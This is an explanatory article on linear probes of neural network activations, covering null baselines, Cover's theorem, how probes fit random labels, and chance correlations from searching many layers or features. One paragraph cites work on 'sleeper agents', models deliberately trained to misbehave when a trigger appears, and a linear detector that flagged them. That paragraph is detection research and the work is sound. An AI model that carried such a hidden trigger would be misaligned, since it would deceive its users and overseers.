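# Chance correlations and null baselines in linear probing of neural networks

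## What is a linear probe, and what is its score supposed to show?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the year a historical figure died, or whether a statement is true. Training changes only the probe and leaves the network as it was. When the predictions are accurate, people usually conclude that the network "represents" the property, and often that it "knows" it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent.

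Accuracy alone is not enough to support that conclusion. A probe on a modern language model has thousands of adjustable weights and often only a few hundred examples to fit, so it can score well by chance. It can also score well by using a confound, something that happens to vary with the property in that dataset. Belinkov (2021) asks in *Probing Classifiers* whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which can't be answered without something to compare it with. The relevant comparison here is a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gets when the thing claimed is absent by construction. Several null baselines are in use and they test different claims, so it is important to specify which claim a score is meant to support.

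### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a part called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. If $h_0$ is the vector at the start, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

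$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the updates from the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, which the formula leaves out.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output back through another, and that output stays there unless a later layer removes it. A difference between true and false statements at layer 20 may therefore be left over from a step that finished at layer 8, or it may have come from the words themselves. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it,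 would not change the model's behaviour. The individual numbers in the vector need not mean anything, so a probe looks for a direction in the space instead.

An activation is the vector a network produces at one layer and one position while processing an input. Its number of dimensions, $d$, is large. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, and the largest model has 126 layers and $d = 16{,}384$.

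### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher runs an experiment of ordinary size, with 500 short factual statements, half of them true, and a model with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, the same dimensions as the smaller Llama. This resembles the set-up in *The Geometry of Truth*, where Marks and Tegmark (2023) used statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." They recorded the residual stream at each statement's final punctuation mark because their preliminary experiments suggested that information about the whole statement gathers there.

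The researcher runs all 500 statements through the frozen network and saves the activation at the full stop, at every layer. She then picks 100 statements at random and puts them aside. The other 400 are the training data, so the number of training examples, $n$, is 400. For a yes-or-no label the standard probe is logistic regression, which computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of 4,096 weights, $b$ is a single constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies. Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

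$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i,\; w \cdot h_i + b) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of statement $i$ and $L$ is a penalty for wrong predictions. For a numerical target, such as a year or a latitude, researchers swap in the squared error for $L$ and drop $\sigma$, and the method is then ridge regression. The last term is the regularisation. It discourages large weights, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly. With ten times as many weights as training examples some restraint of this kind is needed, since an unrestrained probe can usually reproduce the 400 training labels perfectly, whatever they are.

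For that reason, the score on the training data is nearly useless, and researchers report the held-out score, here on the 100 statements the probe has never seen. This score may be accuracy or AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with 0.5 being chance. For numerical targets it is usually R², the share of the variance in the target that the predictions explain. On held-out data, R² can be negative, which happens when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

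Two 2026 papers illustrate current practice. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* fits one regularised logistic regression per layer, with a fixed penalty and an 80/20 split. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses ridge probes. It first puts every dimension on a common scale, using only the training data, then tries penalties from ¼ to 32 and keeps the one with the smallest error on the remaining 20%. Because that 20% helped to choose the penalty, the final score should ideally come from a further set of data.

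### Thermometers and craftspeople

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), but Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers, attaching a linear classifier to every layer to predict the image's category. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points to take readings without disturbing anything. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum, and the reading is fairly well defined.

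On ResNet-50, a standard network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, the probes' error rate fell almost without interruption from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Processing an image cannot add information about what the image shows, so the early layers must contain at least as much of it as the late ones. Alain and Bengio concluded that the form of the information improves with depth, making it easier for a linear classifier to use. A probe score therefore measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information, and a low score is poor evidence that the information is missing. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from a low score among the inappropriate uses of probing.

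Alain and Bengio also saw the danger in having too many features. Some layers of another network, Inception v3, have hundreds of thousands, so the researchers gave each probe a random 1,000 of them. They did this partly to save storage and partly to avoid probes that can fit random labels, which they said would make the measurements "entirely meaningless".

The thermometer comparison is imperfect because a probe, unlike a thermometer, learns from labelled examples. Hewitt (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed comparing probes to craftspeople instead, since the result depends on the worker's skill as well as the material. He also observed that one can train a classifier to label a camera's photographs, and nobody concludes from this that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

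### Five claims behind one number

Hewitt distinguishes the hypothesis researchers would like to establish from the one they actually test. The first is that a network has developed a notion of some property and encodes it because doing so helps with its task. The second is much narrower. It is that the activations have features that predict the property, that a specified type of probe can find them when trained in a specified way on a specified dataset, and that the predictions generalize to held-out examples and beat those from some baseline representation. Most arguments about probing concern the difference between these two hypotheses. People use a high score to support at least five different claims.

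| Claim | What bears on it |
|---|---|
| The labels are predictable from the activations beyond luck | A permutation test: shuffle the labels, rerun the whole procedure and compare the scores |
| The probe reads a general property and not the identity of items | A control task: give each recurring word or item a random label, which a probe can only memorise |
| Training put the information there | An untrained-network baseline: fit the same probe on the same architecture with randomised weights |
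| The information goes beyond simple features of the input | An input baseline: predict the label from word counts, length or averaged word vectors |
| The network uses the information | Interventions on the network; no baseline score can settle it |

The null hypothesis for a linear probe is that the labels have no connection with the activations. If that is true, the probe can only guess, and the number of test statements it gets right out of 100 behaves roughly like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A run of 100 tosses gives 60 or more heads about 2.8% of the time, so a probe with 60 correct answers has a p-value of about 0.028. Because this calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is not the probability that the result was luck. The calculation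 also assumes a single probe chosen in advance. Someone who trains a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best score has had 32 chances to get a high score by luck.

Suppose the probe gets 90 right. The p-value is now far below one in a quadrillion, but this is evidence only against pure guessing. The 500 statements might cover just 50 cities, with ten statements each, and most of the statements about Paris might happen to be true. A probe that has only learned to detect Paris would then do well on the Paris statements in the test set without having learned anything about truth. Or the false statements might tend to be longer, or to name more obscure countries. If a predictor that uses only word counts gets 88 right, the activations have added almost nothing beyond what the words already provide.

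A high probe score on a trained network does not by itself show that training produced what the probe found. Alain and Bengio tested a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, and probe error still fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, because random transformations of an image can make it easier to classify. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give the general argument in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*. Drawing on older results, they explain that a linear probe can recover almost any reasonably smooth quantity from enough random features. In their simulation, two hidden numbers determine each input, and a probe recovered both with an R² close to 1 from a network with random weights and a width of only about 100 units. They also found that pretrained vision models have structure that random features lack, but they needed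 measures other than the probe score to see it.

Whether the network uses the information is a different sort of question, because a probe and the network it reads never interact. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a certain property had the same value in every example, so that it was no help with the task. Probes could still extract the property with high accuracy. To find out about use, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. One way is to delete the component of each activation that lies along the probe's direction:

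$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If deleting a component changes the network's behaviour, the component probably mattered, though an imprecise deletion can also damage other information. If nothing changes, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution.

Marks and Tegmark pushed activations along the probe's direction instead, and their results show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means that the push did nothing and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with as much confidence as it labels true ones. For LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from logistic regression on statements about cities scored 0.13, while the direction from the average false activation to the average true one scored 0.77. As classifiers, the two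 probes were about equally accurate on the statements in question. The difference almost vanished in the 70-billion-parameter model (0.55 against 0.58), so it depends on the model as well as the method.

A finer-grained experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. Removing 23 features that weighed heavily in the probe and also strongly influenced the model's choice between "True" and "False" flipped 10.5% of the answers on average over five repeats. Removing the same number of features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%. So the probe's direction contained features the model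 uses, mixed with many that it uses less or not at all.

The claim about use can hold even when another of the five claims fails. For example, a network may use something as crude as sentence length, in which case the claim about going beyond simple input features fails. Not every application needs all five claims to hold. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2024 on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. That is enough for someone who only wants to detect such cases, provided the detector keeps working on new inputs, whether or not the model itself relies on the direction that the detector reads.

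## Why can a linear probe fit almost any labels?

When a linear probe has more weights than training examples, fitting the labels means solving a system with more unknowns than equations. The researcher in the running example has 400 training statements and 4,096 weights. Suppose she replaces the true labels with coin tosses. She can still look for a $w$ with $w \cdot h_i = 1$ for every statement that got heads and $w \cdot h_i = -1$ for every statement that got tails. This gives 400 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have infinitely many exact solutions as long as no activation is a linear combination of the others. Each solution is a probe that classifies every training statement correctly, even though the labels are random.

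This argument works only while $n$ is at most $d$. A classifier can fit labels beyond this limit because it needs to get only the sign of $w \cdot h_i$ right, not the exact value. We can find exactly how far beyond by counting the labelings it can fit.

### Counting the separable labellings

There are $2^n$ ways to give each of $n$ points one of two labels. A labelling is separable if some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on) has all the points with one label on one side and all the others on the other side. For hyperplanes through the origin in $d$ dimensions, the number of separable labellings is

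$$S(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

provided the points are in general position, which means that every set of $d$ or fewer of them is linearly independent. Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian meet this condition with probability 1. Nothing else about their arrangement affects the count.

The formula is usually named after the information theorist Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965. His report from the previous year, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), lists several earlier proofs, all variants of one by the geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

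Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Take a separable labelling of $n$ points and add a new point. If one of the separating hyperplanes can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the first case covers $S(n, d-1)$ labellings. Hence

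$$S(n+1,d) = S(n,d) + S(n,d-1)$$

and repeating this step down to a single point gives the sum of binomial coefficients.

Most probes have an intercept $b$, so their hyperplanes need not pass through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every activation turns the intercept into one more weight, and the formula then applies with $d+1$ in place of $d$. For four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, it gives

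$$S(4,3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$$

out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are those that give each pair of opposite corners its own label. For three points the count is 8 out of 8. Learning theorists express this by saying that lines in the plane have a Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of 3, the largest number of points for which some arrangement allows every labelling. For a probe with an intercept the VC dimension is $d+1$, which is 4,097 in the running example.

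The fraction of labellings that are separable, $S(n,d)/2^n$, equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $n = 2d$, the number of tosses is odd, so heads are in the minority exactly half the time, and half of all labellings are separable. Cover also considered adding randomly labelled points until no hyperplane can separate them. The average number of points that can be separated before this happens is $2d$, or two per weight.

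In high dimensions, the share of labellings that are linearly separable drops abruptly as examples are added. For a probe with 4,096 weights and an intercept, half of all labellings are separable at 8,194 examples. At 7,800 examples, fewer than one random labelling in 100,000 is inseparable, and at 8,600, fewer than one in 100,000 is separable. The running example, with 400, is far below this range, so all $2^{400}$ labellings (about $10^{120}$) are separable.

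Probing experiments on current models are usually in the separable range. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a linear classifier could fit the training set without error on six datasets with their real labels, at each of 28 layers. It could in 152 of the 168 cases, though the number is approximate because the optimiser did not always converge. Separability also means that an unregularised logistic regression probe has no best solution. Once $w$ separates the classes, doubling $w$ reduces the loss further, so the weights grow until the software stops.

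### Noise and the training R²

Regression probes have a similar problem, and it sets in gradually. Suppose the target is pure noise, such as a random number for each example, and a least-squares probe with an intercept predicts it from $p$ features. As long as $p$ is less than $n-1$, the expected R² on the training data is

$$E[R^2_{\text{train}}] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

Fitting an intercept removes the mean of the $n$ random targets, leaving a random vector in $n-1$ dimensions. Least squares projects this vector onto the space spanned by the $p$ features, which on average captures a fraction $p/(n-1)$ of its squared length. With 300 features and 1,000 examples, the expected training R² is therefore 300/999, or about 0.30. Normally distributed noise would rarely give a value more than 0.04 away from this, so a training R² of 0.30 is typical when the features are unrelated to the targets. With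 4,096 features, the expected R² is 0.82 for 5,000 examples and 1 for 400.

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, found the same behaviour outside idealised data. They attached random labels to images from standard collections, computed features from the images with fixed transformations, and fitted linear models with almost no regularisation. For least squares, theory predicts a training loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p/n)$, compared with $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for always predicting zero, so the model appears to explain a share $p/n$ of the random labels. Their measurements were indistinguishable from the prediction. If the features have full rank, the fit becomes perfect at $n = p$ for least squares and at $n = 2p$ for linear classifiers, whatever the distribution of the data.

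### What lowers the count in practice

Low rank can make $d$ misleading. If the activations lie exactly in a smaller subspace, the dimension of that subspace replaces $d$ in the formulas, as Gerace and colleagues note. For example, when three points lie on a line, no linear boundary can separate the middle point from the outer two. Only 6 of the 8 labellings are therefore separable, which matches $S(3,2)$, the count for one dimension and an intercept. Duplicates also matter, because no probe can give different labels to two identical activations.

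Activations usually lie near a smaller subspace but not exactly in it, with most of their variance in relatively few directions and a little in all the others. An unregularised probe can still use those other directions to fit the labels, because it can give very large weights to directions with little variance. Consistent with this, Gerace and colleagues found that the training loss on random labels depends on how the variance is distributed when regularisation is substantial, but not when it is close to zero.

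For ridge regression the effect has a simple form. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the singular values of the centred training activations. Each $s_j$ measures how widely the activations spread along one of their principal directions. Without a penalty the probe reproduces the component of the targets along each direction in full. With a penalty $\lambda$, as Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, shows, it reproduces only a fraction $s_j^2/(s_j^2+\lambda)$ of that component. Adding up these fractions gives the effective degrees of freedom:

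$$\mathrm{df}(\lambda) = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ multiplies $\lVert w\rVert^2$ in an objective that sums the squared errors. If the objective averages them, $n\lambda$ replaces $\lambda$. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) derives the same quantity from a more general definition and notes that it never exceeds the smaller of $n$ and $p$. A direction counts as nearly one parameter when $s_j^2$ is far above $\lambda$ and as nearly zero when $s_j^2$ is far below it.

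As an illustration, take 400 activations with $s_j^2 = 1{,}000$ in 50 directions and $s_j^2 = 1$ in the other 349. The expected training R² on pure noise follows from the same fractions:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Effective degrees of freedom | Expected training R² on noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 399 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 224 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 49 | 0.14 |

The number of dimensions, 4,096, no longer appears in the result. Two probes on the same activations can therefore differ greatly in their capacity to fit noise, which is a good reason for papers to report the penalty.

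Even a strong penalty does not always prevent memorisation. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction of a ridge probe approaches the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which leaves nothing to tune. If 400 activations were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, this probe would still fit about 99.9% of random training labels, because each activation contributes to its own class average and is nearly perpendicular to the others. If they were spread over 50 dimensions, it would fit about 64%. So regularisation limits memorisation only to the extent that the activations are concentrated in a few directions.

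Large datasets are the more dependable remedy. Probes for parts of speech and similar properties use every token as an example, so $n$ can reach the hundreds of thousands. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the expected training R² on noise is 0.04, and random labels have practically no chance of being linearly separable. These figures hold only if each token gets its own random label. If every occurrence of a word shares one label, the probe only has to memorise one label per distinct word.

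### The peak in error near n = d

It would be natural to expect held-out error to grow steadily as dimensions are added to a fixed number of examples. For an unregularised least-squares probe it rises to a peak where $d$ is close to $n$ and then falls again. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the shape of the curve. Their simplest case has independent features of equal variance and a target that is a linear function of the features plus noise. Let $r^2$ be the variance of the predictable part, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and $\gamma = d/n$. When $d$ and $n$ are large, the error on new examples, over and above the unavoidable noise, is

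$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for } \gamma < 1, \qquad r^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} \quad \text{for } \gamma > 1$$

Both expressions go to infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 1$, the probe has just enough weights to fit the training targets exactly, including their noise, and essentially only one set of weights does so. The training data vary very little along some directions, so fitting the noise along them takes huge weights, which make predictions for new examples very inaccurate. Textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduce ridge regression as a remedy for this instability.

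With more dimensions than examples, there are many exact fits, and the formula applies to the one with the smallest weights. Extra dimensions spread the same fit over more weights, so each can be smaller and the noise has less effect. But they also increase the first term in the second expression, because the weights can only point in directions that the $n$ training examples span, and these make up a shrinking share of the space.

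This is awkward for anyone who compares models of different sizes. Imagine three models with widths of 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 that represent a quantity equally well, so that a perfect linear probe would reach an R² of 0.83 on each ($r^2 = 5\sigma^2$). The formulas, and the corresponding one for ridge regression with the best possible penalty, give these held-out scores:

| Width $d$ | 5,000 examples, no penalty | 20,000 examples, no penalty | 5,000 examples, best penalty |
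|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 16,384 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Without a penalty, the widest model does better than the middle one at 5,000 examples but much worse at 20,000, although the information is the same throughout. The best penalty removes the peak but does not make the scores equal, because a wider space still takes more data to search.

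Real activations are probably closer to a more favorable case that Hastie and colleagues also studied, in which the features all reflect a small number of hidden variables that the target also depends on. Each additional feature is another noisy measurement of the same variables, and the error can keep falling as $d$ grows beyond $n$. The best penalty is close to zero when $d$ is much larger than $n$. Activations from a given layer may not fit this case for a given label.

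Gao and colleagues' results contain what looks like a real instance of the distortion. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and ordinary posts, they compared a logistic probe whose light penalty depended only on the number of examples with one whose penalty they tuned on separate data. Average held-out accuracy over the layers of three Qwen 2.5 models was as follows:

| Model | Preset penalty | Tuned penalty |
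|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| 7 billion parameters | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| 32 billion parameters | 66.3% | 74.0% |

Larger models appear to represent hatefulness slightly worse with the preset penalty and better with the tuned one. Gao and colleagues did not isolate width as the cause. In a separate experiment, they varied $n$ at a fixed width and found that accuracy broadly followed the trend theory predicts from $n/d$. The median rank correlation was 0.86 over 12 settings, but they picked the penalty that gave the best match in each setting. A comparison between models should at least tune the penalty separately for each one, and it is more convincing if the ranking stays the same when $n$ changes.

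### Random labels on held-out data

In the running example, a probe can fit every labelling perfectly, so a perfect training fit is no evidence that the network represents the property. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit all the training labels put it on one side and others put it on the other. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. When $d$ is large and the labels are random but separable, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous even with ten training points per dimension. For the researcher with 400 statements, the training labels alone therefore do not determine the probe's answer on any held-out statement. The answer also depends on which of the many perfect fits the training procedure produces, and regularisation determines that fit.

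That holds for real labels as well, yet probes trained on real labels often predict well. The pattern-recognition website 37steps criticises Cover's analysis for treating all labellings as equally probable, which real ones never are, and calls such theories "almost of no use to pattern recognition". This is a fair complaint if the goal is to predict how well a classifier will work, but a null baseline requires equally probable labellings because they describe an experiment in which the labels are unrelated to the activations.

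However perfectly the probe in that experiment fits its training data, its expected performance on held-out statements is at chance level, with an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.5. Expected held-out R² can be below zero, because fitting noise adds error to the probe's predictions. The unregularised probe with 300 features and 1,000 examples explains 30% of the variance of pure noise in training, but its expected held-out R² is about −0.43.

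These are averages, and any single test set can come out higher or lower. They also hold only if the held-out labels are independent of the training labels. If the researcher tosses one coin per city instead of one per statement, and the same cities appear in both sets, the probe can beat chance by memorising cities.

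## How high can a meaningless probe score on held-out data?

If a probe has learned nothing, each of its answers on 100 held-out statements is right with probability ½. The standard deviation of its accuracy is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points, and about 95% of such probes score between 40% and 60%. Neither the number of dimensions nor the number of training examples affects this spread. Only the number of test statements matters, and halving the spread takes four times as many of them. With 400 the standard deviation is 2.5 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.6.

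AUROC is about as noisy as accuracy. On a test set of $n$ examples, half of them positive, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation close to $1/\sqrt{3n}$. For 100 examples that is 0.058, so 95% of uninformative probes score between roughly 0.39 and 0.61.

These figures assume that the test statements are independent. Suppose the 100 statements cover only ten cities, and the probe tends to get all ten statements about a city right or all ten wrong. Its accuracy then varies about as much as the share of heads in ten coin tosses, with a standard deviation near 16 percentage points.

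### Small samples in brain decoding

Neuroscientists ran into this problem early because they often train classifiers on fewer than 100 recordings of brain activity to predict what a person is seeing or doing. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 datasets of pure Gaussian noise, labeled the examples arbitrarily and tested three common classifiers on them. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. Accuracies reached 70% with two classes and small samples. By their calculation, a score is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 70% with 20 examples, 62.5% with 40, 58% with 100 or 53.6% with 500.

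Neither changing the number of folds nor repeating the cross-validation 20 times with new splits solved the problem. Repetition only averages over different splits of the same examples. Combrisson and Jerbi also used real recordings from four patients with electrodes in their brains. They tried to predict an event from activity recorded before it happened, which no classifier should be able to do. When there were few trials, accuracy still strayed far from 50%, as it had with noise.

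Cross-validated accuracy also varies more than independent coin tosses would. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated classifiers with a true accuracy of 75%. With 100 examples, 90% of the cross-validated scores fell within roughly 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, whereas 90% of scores from independent tosses would fall within about 7. The 642 brain-imaging studies he compiled had a median sample size of 89. Many researchers estimate the uncertainty from how much the score varies between folds, but the folds share most of their training data, and in his simulations this method made the error bars at least 30% too narrow.

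### The best of many null scores

So far the researcher has trained one probe. If she trains many and reports the best, she needs to know how high the best of $m$ null scores is likely to be. For a normally distributed score, the probability of landing more than $t$ standard deviations above the mean is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $m$ scores, the expected number that high is therefore at most $m\,e^{-t^2/2}$, which equals 1 when $t = \sqrt{2\ln m}$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one score, this gives a rough size for the best:

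$$\text{best of } m \approx \text{chance} + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

The formula somewhat overestimates the best score, especially for small $m$. With 32 layers and 100 test statements, it gives 50 + 5 × 2.63, or about 63%, while an exact calculation for 32 independent layers gives an average best score of 60.3%. The chance that at least one of the 32 probes classifies 60 or more statements correctly is 60%, compared with 2.8% for a single probe.

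Scores at different layers are correlated, however, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and probes trained on them with the same labels make many of the same mistakes. If the scores at any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.8$, the best of 32 averages 54.6%. The real figure depends on the model and the probe. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports smooth layer profiles for real labels, in which a model's three best candidate layers differed by less than 0.015 on a correlation scale. Choosing among layers this close can add little to the score. Nine of 12 models still scored lower on separate test data than on the data used to choose the layer, which hints that the choice inflated their scores.

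Researchers usually vary more than the layer. Trying four token positions, three prompt wordings and five regularisation penalties at each of 32 layers takes 32 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 1,920 probes. The table gives the expected accuracy of the best probe if every probe performs at chance and all the scores are independent. Scores in a real search are correlated, so the best accuracy expected by chance should be lower.

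| Probes compared | 100 test statements | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 60% | 55% | 53% |
| 1,920 | 67% | 59% | 55% |

Increasing the number of probes from 32 to 1,920 raises the best score expected by chance less than cutting the test set from 400 statements to 100. That score's margin above chance level grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of probes, so a large test set protects well against misleading scores even when nobody has carefully counted the probes tried.

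Varoquaux demonstrated the effect with real brain scans of a person looking at faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every second scanning session, so that a classifier should do no better than chance, and then ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines that differed in the classifier, the smoothing and the number of brain locations used. The pipelines scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. The best pipeline reached 57% on six sessions and 71% on four. Search alone doesn't explain the 71%, because even the best of 50 independent tries on 100 independent examples would average only 61%. Varoquaux points out that observations from the same few sessions are strongly correlated and that the subject's attention may drift, so the effective sample was probably much smaller than the number of scans.

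### Searching for a single feature

Sparse autoencoders make a much larger search easy. A researcher may search a dictionary of 16,384 features, a common size, for the one whose activity best tracks a label. The correlation between a feature and an unrelated label over $n$ examples has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.05 for 400 examples and 0.1 for 100. Since $\sqrt{2\ln 16{,}384} \approx 4.4$, the formula gives a best chance correlation of 0.22 for 400 examples and 0.44 for 100. More exact calculations, which count strong correlations of either sign, give about 0.2 and 0.4.

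With balanced true-or-false labels, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, and a correlation of 0.4 to about 0.73. Choosing one feature out of 16,384 is a form of training, even if nobody trained a probe, so the examples used for the choice are training data and the choice can overfit them. A feature that scores this well by chance is easy to mistake for a discovery, but its expected correlation on new examples is zero.

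These figures treat every feature as active on many examples. A feature that fires on only three of 400 balanced examples can't reach a correlation of even 0.1, though all three have the same label, and features that never fire are not really tries at all. The true maximum for a sparse dictionary is therefore likely to be lower. (Whether such features mean anything is a separate matter from whether one of them matches a label by luck.)

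Drug designers had the same problem half a century ago. They predict a compound's biological activity from numerical descriptors of the molecule, often with many descriptors and few compounds. Topliss and Costello (1972) drew attention to the danger in *Chance correlations in structure-activity studies using multiple regression analysis*, and "chance correlation" has since become a standard term. The glossary entry *chance correlation* (2016) by IUPAC, the international body for chemical terminology, gives an example with 15 compounds and 20 random descriptors. Keeping only the descriptors that look significant leaves about four, with an average fitted R² of 0.81. Four random descriptors chosen in advance would give an average of 4/14, or about 0.29, by the formula for noise in the previous section. The remaining 0.52 comes from choosing the four after seeing the data.

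A later study, *The probability of chance correlation using partial least squares*, examined a method that combines all the descriptors into a few weighted sums. Chance correlations were much rarer than with methods that select individual descriptors. They were most frequent when the number of descriptors equalled the number of compounds and became steadily rarer beyond that, which resembles the peak in error near $n = d$ for unregularised probes. However, with too many irrelevant descriptors, the method also missed perfect correlations that involved only a few descriptors. Probing has a similar trade-off, since a regularised probe on the whole activation is less likely to pick up a chance correlation than a search for the single best feature, but it can miss a feature that carries the label.

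### The dead salmon

The best-known example of an uncorrected search comes from brain imaging. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. They tested each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides space, for a difference in signal between the photograph and rest periods. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 voxels were significant, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

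At that threshold, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives on average. Sixteen is not especially surprising, because the analysis had smoothed the images, which makes neighbouring voxels rise and fall together. False positives then occur in clusters, which makes them look more like real activity. Scores at neighbouring layers of a neural network are also correlated, so a lucky score at layer 14 will often come with lucky scores at layers 13 and 15. A smooth bump across several layers is therefore weak evidence that a result is real.

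Statisticians commonly correct for the number of tests in two ways. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of even one false positive below the chosen level. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results accepted as significant. Bennett and colleagues applied one correction that limits the chance of any false positive and another that limits their share, and no voxels remained with either, even at a threshold of 0.25. For the search over 16,384 features, Bonferroni at the 5% level requires a correlation of about 0.23 with 400 examples and 0.44 with 100. Bonferroni is too strict when tests are strongly correlated, as tests on different layers are. In that case, it is better to shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search and compare its best result with the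 original one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on language models. Its first example is BERT, an early transformer, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through the model, computed the principal components of the activations at each layer and correlated every component with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Many combinations of layer and component passed p < 0.05, which requires a correlation of only about 0.11 when there are 300 sentences. The paper describes this as the easy case, since the correlations are weak enough that a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them. A probe on the same random network also scored above chance in cross-validation, and such a correction does not remove that result so easily. The activations of a random network still carry information about which words a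 sentence contains, so, unlike shuffled labels, they are not a pure null.

### Shuffled labels and random vectors in two studies

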